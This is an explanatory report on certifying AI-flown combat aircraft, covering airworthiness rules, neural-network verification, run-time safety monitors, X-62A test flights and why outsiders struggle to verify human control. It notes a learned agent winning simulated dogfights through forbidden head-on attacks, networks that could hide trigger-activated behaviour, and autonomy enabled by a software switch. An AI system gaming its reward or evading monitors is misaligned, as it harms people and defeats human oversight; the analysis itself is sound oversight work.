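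Some tailoring is unavoidable, since a jet doesn't need rules for propellers. In an older bulletin, the USAF Center of Excellence for Airworthiness told programmes to record why they had left out a criterion, and let them add new ones if nothing in the handbook suited the aircraft. But two aircraft assessed against "MIL-HDBK-516C" may have met quite different standards. An outsider who has read the public handbook still needs a jet's certification basis to know what the Air Force required of it.

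Airworthiness rules give programmes more leeway with uncrewed aircraft. Under Pentagon policy, the risk of losing aircrew may not apply to them, though programmes must still account for people on the ground, property and the environment. The MAWA Forum's *European Military Airworthiness Certification Criteria* (2018) goes further and allows tailoring for aircraft designed to be expendable. This makes sense as safety policy, because losing an empty jet over the sea is much less serious than losing a pilot, but it also means a programme may demand weaker evidence for software whose failure would destroy only the aircraft.

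### What Section 15 asks of software

Section 15 of the American handbook, MIL-HDBK-516C, covers computer systems and software. The European criteria use the same section number. In 2018 the MAWA Forum, a group of national military airworthiness authorities, revised all the European criteria to align with the American handbook.

Under Section 15, engineers first have to identify every *safety-critical function*, assign it an integrity level, and list all the hardware and software that supports it. They then trace each function's complete path through the aircraft, which the handbook calls a thread. For example, the thread for "keep the wings level" might run from the motion sensors through a data bus and the flight control computer to the actuators on the wings. The architecture needs enough redundancy for safety-critical processing to survive a single failure. Later parts of the section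 cover how the developers write, test and install the software. The European version repeatedly refers programmes to DO-178C for the detailed evidence, so the military process uses much of the civil method.

A thread for weapon release would give an inspector the same kind of trail as civil traceability records. One may well exist, because a missile that leaves the aircraft by accident is an obvious safety hazard. Under a related section of the European criteria, special military modes, including weapon arming and release, must not make an aircraft unsafe *when inactive*, and programmes should consider separating those modes from the basic aircraft.

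But that evidence would show only that a fault is unlikely to release a weapon, not whether the mission software may order a release on purpose. An uncrewed jet that chose its own targets could still meet the definition of airworthiness if it flew safely. Weapons reviews and the Pentagon's autonomy policy, which are separate from airworthiness, deal with that choice.

Software updates expose the same gap. Under the 2024 rules, the chief engineer decides whether any change to the aircraft, its software or its use affects airworthiness, and the technical authority has to approve that judgement. If it doesn't, no further airworthiness assessment is necessary. An update that changed how the software ranked targets, but not how the jet flew, might therefore pass through with a short form. (The Air Force has also issued an advisory on AI in safety-critical functions, but the handbook's basic structure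 predates it.)

### Fewer signatures since 2024

The Air Force has been speeding up the process. Previously, a large programme might ask senior acquisition officials to accept risks several times during testing. In April 2024 the Department of the Air Force replaced this with a single acceptance of the design's inherent risks before first flight. The test organisation then manages the risks of testing while engineers continue their assessments. The programme must report any new high risk immediately, and the top acquisition official reviews known high risks at least once a year.

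The same document described separate routes for contractor-owned aircraft and for experiments, with less paperwork where the Air Force judged the risk lower. It reported that the program for the T-7A, a training jet, had already cut the time for software updates by 77% after adopting part of the contractor route. It also predicted that the changes would reduce the airworthiness office's workload by a fifth.

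The Air Force planned to make the changes permanent in a rewrite of its main airworthiness instruction, 62-601, which it published on 30 June 2025. According to AFACPO's digest of acquisition documents, the new version still requires independent design assessments and approval through the technical authority. But signing authority has continued to move to lower levels. In a September 2025 memorandum, the Air Force Test Center (2025) let its chief engineers issue flight releases for test modifications that comply with the handbook. Previously they prepared these releases for the centre's director of engineering to approve. Modifications that do not comply still go to the director. The memorandum was to lapse after a year unless the centre wrote the change into its permanent rules.

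Someone who later tries to reconstruct a decision will find fewer points at which a senior person outside the test team had to look at the evidence and sign. This doesn't necessarily make the aircraft less safe. Repeated signatures on the same risk may add little, and engineers who know the aircraft may judge a small change better than a distant official.

### Europe, and the lesson of the Nimrod

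Europe has no military counterpart to EASA. Each country's authority certifies its own aircraft, choosing from a common set of criteria provided by the MAWA Forum. The forum's rules for tailoring those criteria are fairly strict on paper. A programme may not delete a criterion that applies, and if it modifies one, it must document why and keep the original intent. The forum says tailoring isn't meant to relax the criteria and may make them more demanding for military operations.

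Britain created its authority because an earlier system failed despite having the right documents. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft on a surveillance mission over Afghanistan caught fire shortly after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people aboard died. The Nimrod Review, an independent inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded in October 2009 that escaped fuel had most likely ignited on a hot air duct, and that the design had carried this danger for decades.

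The Nimrod had a *safety case*, a documented argument that an aircraft is safe enough for its intended use. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, prepared it for the Ministry of Defence, and the defence company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. Haddon-Cave found that BAE left around 40% of the hazards open and around 30% unclassified, while giving the ministry the impression that the work was complete. QinetiQ approved the work without properly checking it. The ministry's project team then classed the fire hazard as tolerable. A general belief that the Nimrod must be safe because it had flown for 30 years contributed to these failures.

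Each organisation could say that another was supposed to have checked. Haddon-Cave recommended an independent regulator, and the ministry set up the Military Aviation Authority (MAA) in April 2010. The MAA writes the rules, certifies designs and audits the organisations that build, maintain and fly military aircraft, and it can suspend or withdraw the approvals they need. British rules also make named senior officers who operate the aircraft, known as duty holders, responsible for risk to life. In the American process, it is usually acquisition officials who accept the risks of a design.

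The UK's Military Aviation Authority (MAA) is independent of project teams and squadrons, but it now sits within the Defence Safety Authority, which is part of the Ministry of Defence. A foreign government that distrusted the ministry would have little reason to trust the MAA's assurances about a secret aircraft.

### Who outside the programme sees the evidence?

Several other bodies can look into an American programme after, or alongside, the airworthiness engineers. Their powers differ a great deal.

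| Body | What it can see | What it may publish | Can it stop a flight? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon's operational test office | Any records and data in the department that it considers necessary | A public annual report; fuller restricted and classified reports | No, but it can hold up full-rate production of a major system |
| Government Accountability Office | Most programme records, with the right clearances | Public reports, after the Pentagon has checked them for sensitive information | No, but Congress can act on its findings |
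| Air Force accident board | Wreckage, flight data, maintenance records and witnesses | Usually a public report on the causes | No, but commanders can ground aircraft on its evidence |
| Allied airworthiness authority | The other authority's processes, and whatever aircraft data the owner shares | Usually little more than the fact of recognition | Only flights under its own authority |

*Operational testers* come closest to examining who controls what, because they study whether a system works in realistic missions with the people who will use it. Congress created the Pentagon's test office in 1983 partly because it didn't trust the services to evaluate their own weapons. A major programme can't normally go beyond low-rate production until operational testing is complete and the office has reported. If testers on such a programme found that an uncrewed jet could attack without the approval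 its operators expected, they could report this to Congress.

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office cut to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, roughly half its previous size, and ended its contractor support. He argued that it duplicated work the services already did. The services do have their own test organisations, but these answer to the leaders of the service that is buying the weapon. Public access had already narrowed. Since its report for the 2021 fiscal year, the office has produced a restricted edition with details it leaves out of the public one. Readers of the public edition can't tell whether an entry is short because there were no problems to report or because the office withheld them.

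*Congressional auditors* work for the legislature instead of the Pentagon, which makes the Government Accountability Office (GAO) the most independent body in the table. It mostly examines cost, schedule and management, and relies on test results that others have produced. In a 2018 report, *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity*, the GAO disclosed that between 2012 and 2017 testers found mission-critical weaknesses in nearly all the weapon systems under development that they tested. A two-person team got into one system in an hour and took full control of it in a day. Because the GAO didn't name the systems, the public learned that the problem was widespread, but a foreign government couldn't have used the report to judge any one aircraft.

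Accident board reports can show plainly what the code of a highly secret aircraft did at a given moment, which few other public documents do. In January 2025 an F-35A crashed at Eielson Air Force Base in Alaska. The Air Force's board reported that water in the hydraulic fluid had frozen inside the landing gear and kept it from extending properly. The sensors then indicated that the jet was on the ground while it was flying, so the flight control software switched to its ground mode. The jet became uncontrollable and the pilot ejected.

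The Air Force also runs a separate safety investigation after a serious accident, and keeps much of it confidential so that witnesses and manufacturers will speak freely. The public report therefore omits some of what investigators learned. The Air Force convenes a board only after an accident, so it might not convene one for a jet that exceeded its authority and then landed safely.

The National Transportation Safety Board, a civilian agency, normally investigates a military crash only if civil aviation is involved. For example, it led the inquiry into the January 2025 collision of an Army helicopter and an airliner near Washington, which killed 67 people.

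Allied authorities have the best chance of seeing another country's technical evidence, because they may buy the aircraft, maintain it or put their own people aboard. To avoid repeating each other's work, they use *recognition*, in which one authority examines how another operates and then accepts some of its approvals. Under US Department of Defense policy, an American authority may base its approval on a foreign military one, but must first examine the foreign authority's approval process and address any differences in configuration, mission and operating environment. American authorities can also issue recognition certificates that allow US personnel to fly on an ally's military aircraft.

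Shared rules make it easier for military regulators to recognise each other's work. Australia's regulator, DASA, based its airworthiness rules on the European ones, and its *Amendments to DASR 21 for Incorporation of EMAR 21 Edition 3.0* proposes to bring its design and production rules into line with the latest European edition. DASA's *Notification of Change* (2024) describes how the regulator may have to revise its agreements with others when its own rules change. In Britain, the MAA has written duties from a recognition agreement into its standing rules, so units must set out how they assure maintenance done under such arrangements.

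Recognition works because the authorities trust each other and all want aircraft that don't crash. An ally that relies on recognition has examined how the other country's engineers make decisions, but may never have inspected the software they approved. If the ally buys the aircraft, its own authority can ask for more information, but the seller decides how much to provide. If the seller refuses, the most the buyer can do is decline to approve the aircraft for its own forces, which would not affect the seller's fleet.

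## Can a learned controller be certified, even with full access?

An airworthiness authority with the neural network's weights, the training data, the simulator and access to the engineers still couldn't certify the network the way it certifies a spoiler controller. Civil regulators have begun to accept learned software whose failure would do little harm, but they have no agreed method for certifying a network whose failure could destroy the aircraft. Engineers who want to fly such a network anyway mostly leave it unproven and surround it with simpler software that they can check.

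### Where the paper trail ends

A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations. Each artificial neuron multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes the sum on, often after replacing a negative sum with zero. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights until the outputs score well. The program that does the arithmetic is short and conventional, and a developer can trace every line to a requirement such as "multiply these two tables of numbers". But the network's behaviour comes almost entirely from the weights. Engineers could retrain a network to turn the aircraft left where it used to turn right without changing any code.

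In a conventional program that controls an aircraft's spoilers, an auditor can point to the line that checks whether the pilot has armed the lever. A network that has learned to stay above a minimum height has no such line, because that behavior depends on thousands of weights that also contribute to everything else the network does.

Structural coverage doesn't work for neural networks either. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can produce 100% coverage. In conventional code, engineers have to write more tests to reach full coverage, and one of those may expose a fault. With a network, they can meet the requirement with one test and still know almost nothing about how the network will respond to a different input.

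Engineers could instead test many combinations of input values. If a network has five inputs and they try 100 values of each, they need ten billion tests, which a computer running a million tests per second finishes in under three hours. With ten inputs, the same computer needs about three million years. Even then, they would not know for certain how the network behaves between the values they tried.

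A neural network whose weights no longer change gives the same output for the same input, unless its designers add randomness on purpose, so it is misleading to call such a network "non-deterministic", as officials often do. Bezzecchi and colleagues similarly argue that the outputs follow from correlations in the training data, not from requirements that a human wrote, and are neither random nor unpredictable. The certification problem is that nobody has a full description of the behaviour to check the network against.

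A looser framework than DO-178C doesn't remove this problem. NASA and the FAA have supported three "overarching properties" that developers could argue for in whatever way suits their product. The developer has to show that the intended behaviour is the right one, that the software behaves as intended in foreseeable conditions, and that anything in it beyond the intended behaviour does no unacceptable harm. *ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw) applies these properties to a learned system that detects the devices attached to an avionics computer, and finds several ways the argument for it could fail. The third property looks especially hard to show for a neural network, because engineers can't separate the weights that do the required job from those that do something extra.

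### What military regulators ask for instead

The main American military guidance on certifying learned controllers is the Air Force's *Using AI/Complex Functions to Support Safety Critical Functionality* (2022), a short advisory numbered AA-22-02. It covers the use of "complex functions", including neural networks and other software that learns its behaviour, to support safety-critical functions. The Air Force warned that such designs "typically do not meet all" of the verification expectations in Section 15 of its airworthiness handbook, and that the usual tests and analyses may not be enough.

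The advisory, AA-22-02, doesn't forbid learned software. Programmes may have to design a special architecture and agree on a tailored set of standards and methods of compliance, and the Air Force recommends that they consult its specialists early. The U.S. Air Force bulletin *Airworthiness Advisories* says that an advisory serves to raise awareness of flight safety issues. AA-22-02 therefore warns programmes that the ordinary route probably won't work, but leaves the alternative to be negotiated. An inspector with full access would need to read the resulting agreement to find out what evidence the Air Force had accepted for a particular jet.

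The advisory also applies only to safety-critical functions, so it might not cover a network that only ranks targets. The rules on software updates might not cover one either.

The Air Force doesn't appear to have published a successor to the October 2022 advisory, although much has changed since then. AI agents made their first flights on the X-62A about five weeks after the advisory's date.

Britain's Military Aviation Authority reached a similar position three years later. *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (2025) says that the biggest differences from traditional software concern low-level requirements and how to verify them, and that the authority can't yet prescribe a solution that works without "architectural mitigation". This means designing the rest of the aircraft so that less depends on the network. For example, developers might add safety monitors, built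 with traditional techniques, that limit what the whole system can do.

The British notice is more specific than the American one about the network itself. It recommends that developers of early applications use suitable training methods, such as supervised learning on large, high-quality datasets, then freeze the model and use it only in defined conditions. Software that keeps adapting in flight would bring "significant certification challenges". The authority also wants safety cases to state how uncertain any risk estimate is, and it considers exhaustive testing infeasible. For uncrewed aircraft that don't need full certification, it bases the level of scrutiny on the danger to other people and mentions manual overrides and "kill" switches as possible safeguards.

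### Civil standards that start without reinforcement learning

Civil regulators are trying to replace the missing evidence with a new kind. Since 2019, a joint committee of EUROCAE and the engineering standards body SAE International has been working on a standard for machine learning in aviation, which EUROCAE calls ED-324 and SAE calls ARP6983. The standard adds a stage between system design and the software work that DO-178C covers. In that stage, developers document how they collected the data, trained the model and tested it on unseen data. Then they must show that the model performs the same way once it is moved to the aircraft's computer. The committee calls this *learning assurance*.

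This gives an auditor a different kind of trail. With good records, the auditor can trace a model back to its training run and datasets, and perhaps find out why it performs badly in fog. But the auditor still can't tell from those records what rule the model applies.

According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides on the seventh draft, the first issue will cover only supervised-learning models that don't change in service, and only in software up to Level C. Developers can't use it if a fault could have hazardous or catastrophic effects. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee hasn't agreed even on initial guidance for Levels A and B.

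The standard is also late. In August 2025 the committee was working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot and aimed to publish it in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence* still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026.

The FAA's more basic worry is that the standard concentrates on how developers build a model instead of on the finished model. It would rather have developers set measurable requirements for the model itself, such as its expected error and how much its output changes when an input changes slightly. A good process can still produce a bad network, but testing has limits too, because good scores may reflect only the situations that somebody thought to test.

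The FAA has tried its approach on a small case. Collins Aerospace, which makes the Sidekick autonomy software, developed a neural network that recommends a cruising altitude to airline pilots. Pilots can ignore the advice, so the function is only Level D. Collins submitted a description of the network, its training data, its intended operating conditions and its test results, and the FAA agreed on a method for showing compliance. The network was a small part of a larger system, but the FAA did not relax its requirements for that reason. The case shows that regulators can approve a way to certify learned software, though suggesting an altitude is a much less critical task than flying an intercept.

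In Europe, EASA has said that it will at first accept only applications without learned items at Level A or B. On 10 November 2025, it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation (NPA 2025-07) in response to the EU's AI Act. EASA intends them as a general framework that it can later extend to more areas of aviation. They begin with supervised learning and unsupervised learning, the second of which has a model look for patterns in data without being given the right answers. Unmanned Airspace reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 and apply the framework to the rules for each domain. When EASA (2026) summarised its work for a conference that September, it listed the first proposal but not a second.

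Both ED-324 and the first EASA proposal leave out reinforcement learning, a common way to train air-combat agents. The agent tries actions in a simulator and receives a numerical reward, for example when it gets behind its opponent. Over many simulated fights, the algorithm adjusts the agent's weights to favour actions that brought higher rewards. The Brazilian Air Force's research institute has built a simulator in which agents can learn this way. *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* (2026) describes it, along with an alternative in which agents imitate recorded flights by human pilots. Imitation fits the new standards better because it uses a dataset that can be inspected.

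With reinforcement learning, an auditor has no fixed dataset to check. The agent's own choices determine which situations it meets, so it may have almost no experience of those it learned to avoid. The simulator may differ from the real aircraft, and the reward may leave out something the designers cared about. In August 2020, in a simulated contest run by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, an agent from Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot five to nil. It won partly through head-on gun attacks, which pilots are not allowed to practise in training because of the risk of collision. The agent could have learned to win this way even if its programmers had kept excellent records of its training.

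In June 2026 EASA (2026) released a draft concept paper that adds reinforcement learning and automation with no human present, and took comments on it until 12 August. EUROCAE plans to publish, by 30 June 2027, an analysis of what ED-324 lacks for reinforcement learning, and the committee intends to cover reinforcement learning in a second issue of the standard. On that schedule, the CCAs will probably be in service in some numbers before civil aviation has an agreed way to assess agents trained this way.

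### Proving something about a network

Tests cover only the inputs that engineers try. Formal verification is an attempt to cover every input in a chosen range with a mathematical proof. Engineers define a set of inputs X and a set of acceptable outputs Y, and a tool tries to prove that

for every x in X, f(x) is in Y

where f is the network. If the statement is false, the tool may find a counterexample, which is an input in X that produces an unacceptable output.

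A toy network shows how this works and why it gets hard. Its one input, x, lies between −1 and 1. It has two neurons, a = max(0, x) and b = max(0, −x), and its output is y = a + b. The engineers want to prove that y never exceeds 1.5.

The quick method is to follow the ranges through the network. Both a and b lie between 0 and 1, so y lies between 0 and 2. This range is too wide to prove the claim because the method doesn't account for the fact that a and b can't both be positive. The tool therefore splits the problem into two cases. If x is at least 0, then b is 0 and y is at most 1. If x is at most 0, then a is 0 and y is at most 1. Together, the two cases prove the claim.

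Every neuron that can be either on or off may double the number of cases. A network with 300 such neurons has up to 2^300 cases, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Practical tools therefore calculate tighter ranges and split into separate cases only where necessary.

The best-known early success involved ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. It looked up its advice in tables of about two gigabytes, too large for some avionics, so researchers trained 45 small networks as an experimental replacement. Each network had five inputs, such as the distance and direction of the other aircraft, and scored five possible pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn left or right. Each had 300 hidden neurons and about 13,000 weights.

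In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford used a tool called Reluplex to check ten properties of these networks. One property was that the network should prefer "strong right" whenever another aircraft was 250 to 400 feet away, slightly to the left and approaching almost head-on, at any speed within a wide range. Reluplex proved that the network it checked did this for every combination of values in that range. Another property was false, and Reluplex found a situation, which tests might have missed, in which the network gave advice it shouldn't have given.

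The tools have improved a great deal since then, and by 2025 the best could answer most of the ACAS Xu questions in seconds or minutes. The benchmarks in the field's annual competition, VNN-COMP, have ranged from small controllers to an image classifier with about 138 million weights. For the large networks, though, X is usually tiny. A tool might prove that slightly brightening or darkening some pixels in one picture doesn't change the network's answer, but the proof doesn't cover any other picture.

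Faster computers and better algorithms will keep raising the size limit, but they won't help with the harder task of writing down X and Y. A rule like "If an aircraft is close on the left, turn right" is easy to state. Nobody has a comparable formula for "fly a sensible intercept", and if somebody did, engineers might not need a learned planner.

The ACAS Xu proofs also covered only single decisions. To prove that two aircraft never collide, engineers must follow the network's advice, the aircraft's response and the other pilot's behaviour through a whole encounter, and small uncertainties grow at every step. The proof applies only to the network that the tool analysed, and Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that subtle differences can arise when developers move a model from the computers they trained it on to the more limited ones on an aircraft.

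An inspector with full access to the weights could therefore prove some useful, precise statements about a learned controller. But the inspector could still miss hidden behaviour, because a network may act normally except in response to a rare trigger that the inspector doesn't know about.

### Certifying the monitor

Run-time assurance avoids much of this difficulty because engineers don't have to show that the network itself is good. A simple monitor watches the aircraft and takes over if the complex controller is about to break a limit. ASTM International, another standards body, describes this arrangement in its standard F3269. It needs trustworthy information about the aircraft's state, a rule for when to intervene, a switch that the complex controller can't block, and a recovery manoeuvre that works. Engineers use conventional methods to verify these parts and show that the monitor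 will intervene in time.

Crewed fighters already use this idea. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the US Air Force began fitting to F-16s in 2014, compares the jet's predicted path with a map of the terrain. If it predicts a collision, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. In 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a hard turn, and Auto GCAS recovered the diving jet. The system's response didn't depend on why the pilot wasn't pulling up, so it would work the same way if a neural network were flying.

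A simplified example shows how engineers might set the limit. Suppose a jet is diving at 30 degrees and 250 metres per second towards flat ground. The monitor and controls take one second to respond, and the recovery manoeuvre then curves the flight path upwards with a net acceleration of 4 g.

1. *Radius of the pull-up.* The path is an arc of a circle with radius v²/a = 250² / (4 × 9.81), or about 1,590 metres.
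2. *Height lost in the pull-up.* This is the radius times (1 − cos 30°), or about 215 metres.
3. *Height lost during the delay.* The jet descends at 250 × sin 30° = 125 metres per second, so it loses 125 metres.

The monitor must act above about 340 metres. In a 45-degree dive at the same speed, it would have to act above about 640 metres. A real system also needs a margin for errors in the map and the measured height, and more time if the jet first has to roll upright. The calculation doesn't involve the learned controller, so an inspector could check the monitor's rule without knowing how many weights the controller has or how engineers trained it.

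A monitor that suddenly takes over can ruin a manoeuvre that was only slightly too aggressive. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a gentler version. Their software, Guardrails, continually predicts what would happen if the aircraft started a backup manoeuvre now, in this case a level turn of 180 degrees. It finds the smallest safety margin, h, along that predicted path. It then mixes the pilot's command with the backup command, and the backup's share is

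λ = e^(−βh)

where β is a number that the engineers choose. (If h falls below zero, the share stays at 1.) If they set β to 0.01 per metre, for example, the backup gets less than 1% of the control at a margin of 500 metres, about 37% at 100 metres and all of it at zero.

Singletary and colleagues tested the Guardrails software on the X-62A in September 2024, with 14 test points over five flights. A human pilot tried to break limits on height, position and g-force. In one test, the software held the jet between 18,700 and 22,700 feet while the pilot tried to push past both limits. They count all 14 test points as successes, but in the g-force test the measured load exceeded the limits by fractions of a g because the aircraft took a moment to respond to the corrected command.

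That overshoot was harmless, but it shows that the mathematical guarantee covers only a simplified model, which treats the jet as a single point and ignores wind. In that model, limiting the commanded load is enough to keep the actual load within limits. A certifier would have to work out how far the real aircraft can depart from the model and set the limits with a margin for the difference.

A human flew the aircraft on these flights, so they tested the monitor but not how it works with a learned pilot. The nearest evidence for that combination comes from simulation. In *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024), engineers added a related monitor to a neural network trained by reinforcement learning to fly a model of the X-62A. After they tuned the monitor, the simulated aircraft stayed within its limits.

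Monitors can fail too, since they depend on sensors. The Boeing 737 MAX crashed because a simple automatic function overrode the pilots in response to a false sensor reading. A monitor also has to suit the mission. If it is too cautious, it will stop a combat aircraft from flying low to hide from radar, and commanders will want a way to loosen it or switch it off. A certifier would then have to examine who can change the settings, and an air force would have good reason to keep the settings secret, since an opponent who knew the limits could exploit them.

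### AI agents on the X-62A

The X-62A flights show how an air force can fly learned software that it can't yet certify. The aircraft carries safety pilots who can disconnect the AI, and a "safety trip" system that hands back control if the aircraft crosses set limits. With these safeguards, the testers didn't have to establish that each new agent was safe before flying it.

The first campaign ran from 1 to 16 December 2022 and included 12 flights. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory, agents from one programme fought a simulated opponent beyond visual range, while agents from DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme fought simulated dogfights against other AI agents. Engineers could switch between the two sets of software in minutes. An official from the beyond-visual-range programme credited the safety trip system with letting the team change an agent and fly it again within hours,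 without airworthiness problems.

By September 2023 the Air Combat Evolution team had moved on to dogfights against a real F-16 with a human pilot. It began with defensive manoeuvres and then tried nose-to-nose attacks, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were just over a second from meeting. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that the safety pilots never had to disconnect the AI during the dogfights, and that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. In a civil programme, each change would have required reviewing and repeating much of the evidence.

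The results are less useful for judging how reliable the agents were. Officials declined to say how often the AI had beaten the human pilot, according to Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI flown fighter jet* (2024). They said the purpose was to show that they could test such agents safely. Even if all 21 flights had gone perfectly with the same software, the earlier formula for failure-free operation would support only a failure rate below about one flight in seven. Because the software kept changing, the flights are even weaker evidence about any single version.

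Much of the safety also came from the conditions. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022), a hazard analysis for a planned test of a neural-network wingman, illustrates the restrictions such flights involve. The network would fly only inside a test range, in clear weather and within altitude limits that ruled out hitting the ground. Engineers would plan and simulate every scenario beforehand, and a safety pilot would watch throughout. Most of these precautions wouldn't be available in a war.

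Later tests have brought the AI closer to operational equipment. In the intercepts of April 2026, the agents worked from classified infrared data, and The Aviationist's *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (2026) reports that engineers also integrated an agent from an outside supplier during the parallel tests. In July, DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent had flown an ordinary F-16 fitted with an autonomy kit, which controls the jet and its sensors. This design helps a certifier because the older, proven core software is unchanged and the pilot can switch between human and AI control.

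All of these aircraft had a pilot aboard. With no pilot aboard a CCA, its monitor and an operator on the ground or in another aircraft, who may lose the radio link, have to do the safety pilot's job. Airworthiness rules are also looser for uncrewed aircraft, so an approval may mean mainly that the network is unlikely to crash the jet into people.

### Safe flight and lawful targets

Run-time assurance works for flight because engineers can define the danger using quantities that sensors measure, such as height, speed and distance. But whether a target is lawful depends on what the object is, what it is doing and what else an attack would harm. Suppose a learned component mistakes an airliner for a military transport, and the jet intercepts it while staying above its minimum height, inside its permitted airspace and within its g-limits. The monitor would not intervene, and the flight-safety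 evidence could all be correct, even though the aircraft was about to attack civilians.

Engineers could add a second monitor to check the target's identity. But it would need to recognise aircraft from sensor data, the kind of task that led the designers to use a learned component, and it might make the same mistakes as that component. The monitor could instead use cruder rules, such as refusing to fire at any aircraft that is in a civil air corridor or broadcasting a civil transponder code. Those rules would prevent some disasters, but they wouldn't protect an airliner outside the corridor with a broken transponder.

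The recovery action, at least, is easier for weapons than for flight. A diving jet has to perform a difficult maneuver within a second or two, whereas a jet with a doubtful target can usually hold its fire. A simple gate could therefore block a missile until an operator approved the launch, and treaty inspectors might find the gate easier to examine than a network. But it couldn't check whether the approved target was lawful.

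## Why is it hard for an outsider to tell whether AI is in control?

Most outsiders have far less access than the airworthiness authorities described so far. A rival state, a treaty body or a member of the public normally can't inspect the code or the network's weights, or talk to the engineers. Governments and companies can keep this information secret in several ways, and even honest ones have good reasons to do so. But openness would solve only part of the problem, because the same aircraft can attack with or without human approval, and its software can change after an inspector leaves.

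### Four kinds of secrecy

*Classification* is the best-known barrier. US officials may classify information only if its disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security and it belongs to a listed category. The version of the list on CustomsMobile, a website that republishes federal regulations, includes weapons systems and the "vulnerabilities or capabilities" of systems. A combat jet's avionics code fits both descriptions.

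Export controls also cover information that isn't classified. *The United States Munitions List* (Department of State, 2022) applies to military articles and services and to "related technical data", so an American company generally needs government permission to show a foreign engineer the design of a listed item. One revision of the list, *Amendment to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations*, refers to "threat-adaptive autonomous flight control systems". A foreign treaty inspector might therefore need an export authorisation as well as a security clearance.

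Suppliers hold *proprietary rights* to their software, so a government can buy the use of a program without buying the right to read its source code or show it to others. Mako, writing for the Lieber Institute, warns that many commercial autonomy products rely on proprietary algorithms, which limits how thoroughly even the US government can examine them in its legal reviews of weapons. The government owns the A-GRA interface standard, but that doesn't give it the code on the supplier's side of the interface.

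*Anti-tamper protection* is built into the equipment. The Department of Defense's *Anti-Tamper (AT)* (2015) defines it as engineering meant to prevent or delay the exploitation of critical information in a weapon, so that reverse engineering doesn't help others develop countermeasures, acquire the technology or alter the system. The policy also covers exported weapons, so an ally that buys an aircraft may own a computer it can't open. According to the Department of Defense's *What Is Anti Tamper*, detecting tampering may trigger "an action or a penalty". The page gives no examples, but a protected computer might erase its encryption keys.

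A government that wanted to admit inspectors could declassify documents, grant export licences and negotiate with the supplier. But the avionics would still have anti-tamper protection, and the inspectors would have to rely on the same government to disable it properly.

### Why an honest state would refuse

The code of a combat aircraft would help an enemy fight it. For example, many fighter radars filter out the ground by discarding echoes that seem to move at the same speed as the ground, so a pilot who turns side-on to such a radar can disappear from it. Pilots already know the general trick, but from the code they could learn exactly how far to turn and how many seconds the software would keep searching for them. Other parts of the code might show how the aircraft distinguishes a jet engine from a decoy flare, or contain a fault that lets an attacker crash the mission computer.

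Learned components carry a similar risk. An opponent with a copy of a network's weights could run the network millions of times to search for a paint pattern or manoeuvre that made it misidentify an aircraft. An attacker could also find counterexamples with the same formal verification tools an inspector would use. In *Through a Glass, Darkly*, a paper for a Canadian think tank, Marijan (2025) adds that too much openness could show hostile actors how to poison a system's data or interfere with its operation. She expects military AI to remain highly classified and thinks extensive outside audits are unlikely.

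*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2020) argues that the main obstacle to arms control in general is that monitoring must reveal enough about a state's weapons to show that it is complying, but not so much that it threatens the state's security. For some weapons, no level of access may satisfy both conditions.

A refusal is therefore weak evidence of cheating. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20% chance that its rival has broken a promise about human control. It expects a cheating state to refuse inspection every time and an honest one to refuse 95% of the time. If the rival refuses, the estimated chance of cheating rises only to

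0.20 / (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.95) ≈ 21%

If honest states refused only 10% of the time, the same refusal would raise it to about 71%.

Better monitoring technology doesn't necessarily help. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers a possible agreement to monitor the computing power that the United States and China use to train AI. The data that would show compliance could also expose each side's bottlenecks and military priorities, and better analysis would reveal more about both compliance and these secrets. Each state would also have to worry that its rival could store the data and learn more from it with future tools.

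Daley borrows a comparison between missile silos, which are large, fixed and fairly easy to identify from a distance, and fermenters, which can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. An inspector who enters a fermentation plant may also see trade secrets unrelated to weapons. An aircraft's mission computer is more like the fermenter, since the same unit may handle navigation, sensor data and weapons.

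### One aircraft, two ways to attack

Even if a government accepted these risks and let inspectors in, the inspectors would still have trouble. Gubrud and Altmann (2013) explain why in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, a paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of academics that supports limits on military robots. They argue that a ban on all uncrewed armed vehicles would be straightforward to verify, because inspectors could see that most of them had no room for people. A rule that allows remote control but forbids autonomous attack is much harder to verify.

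One example is a weapon that can find, track, identify and prioritise targets by itself, and can control the attack once a human gives the signal. Making it fully autonomous might be "as simple as throwing a (software) switch". A remotely controlled aircraft with good sensors and a general-purpose computer might need only new software to become fully autonomous.

A simplified rule for releasing a missile shows how small the difference could be:

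release = valid track AND inside permitted zone AND (human approval OR approval not required)

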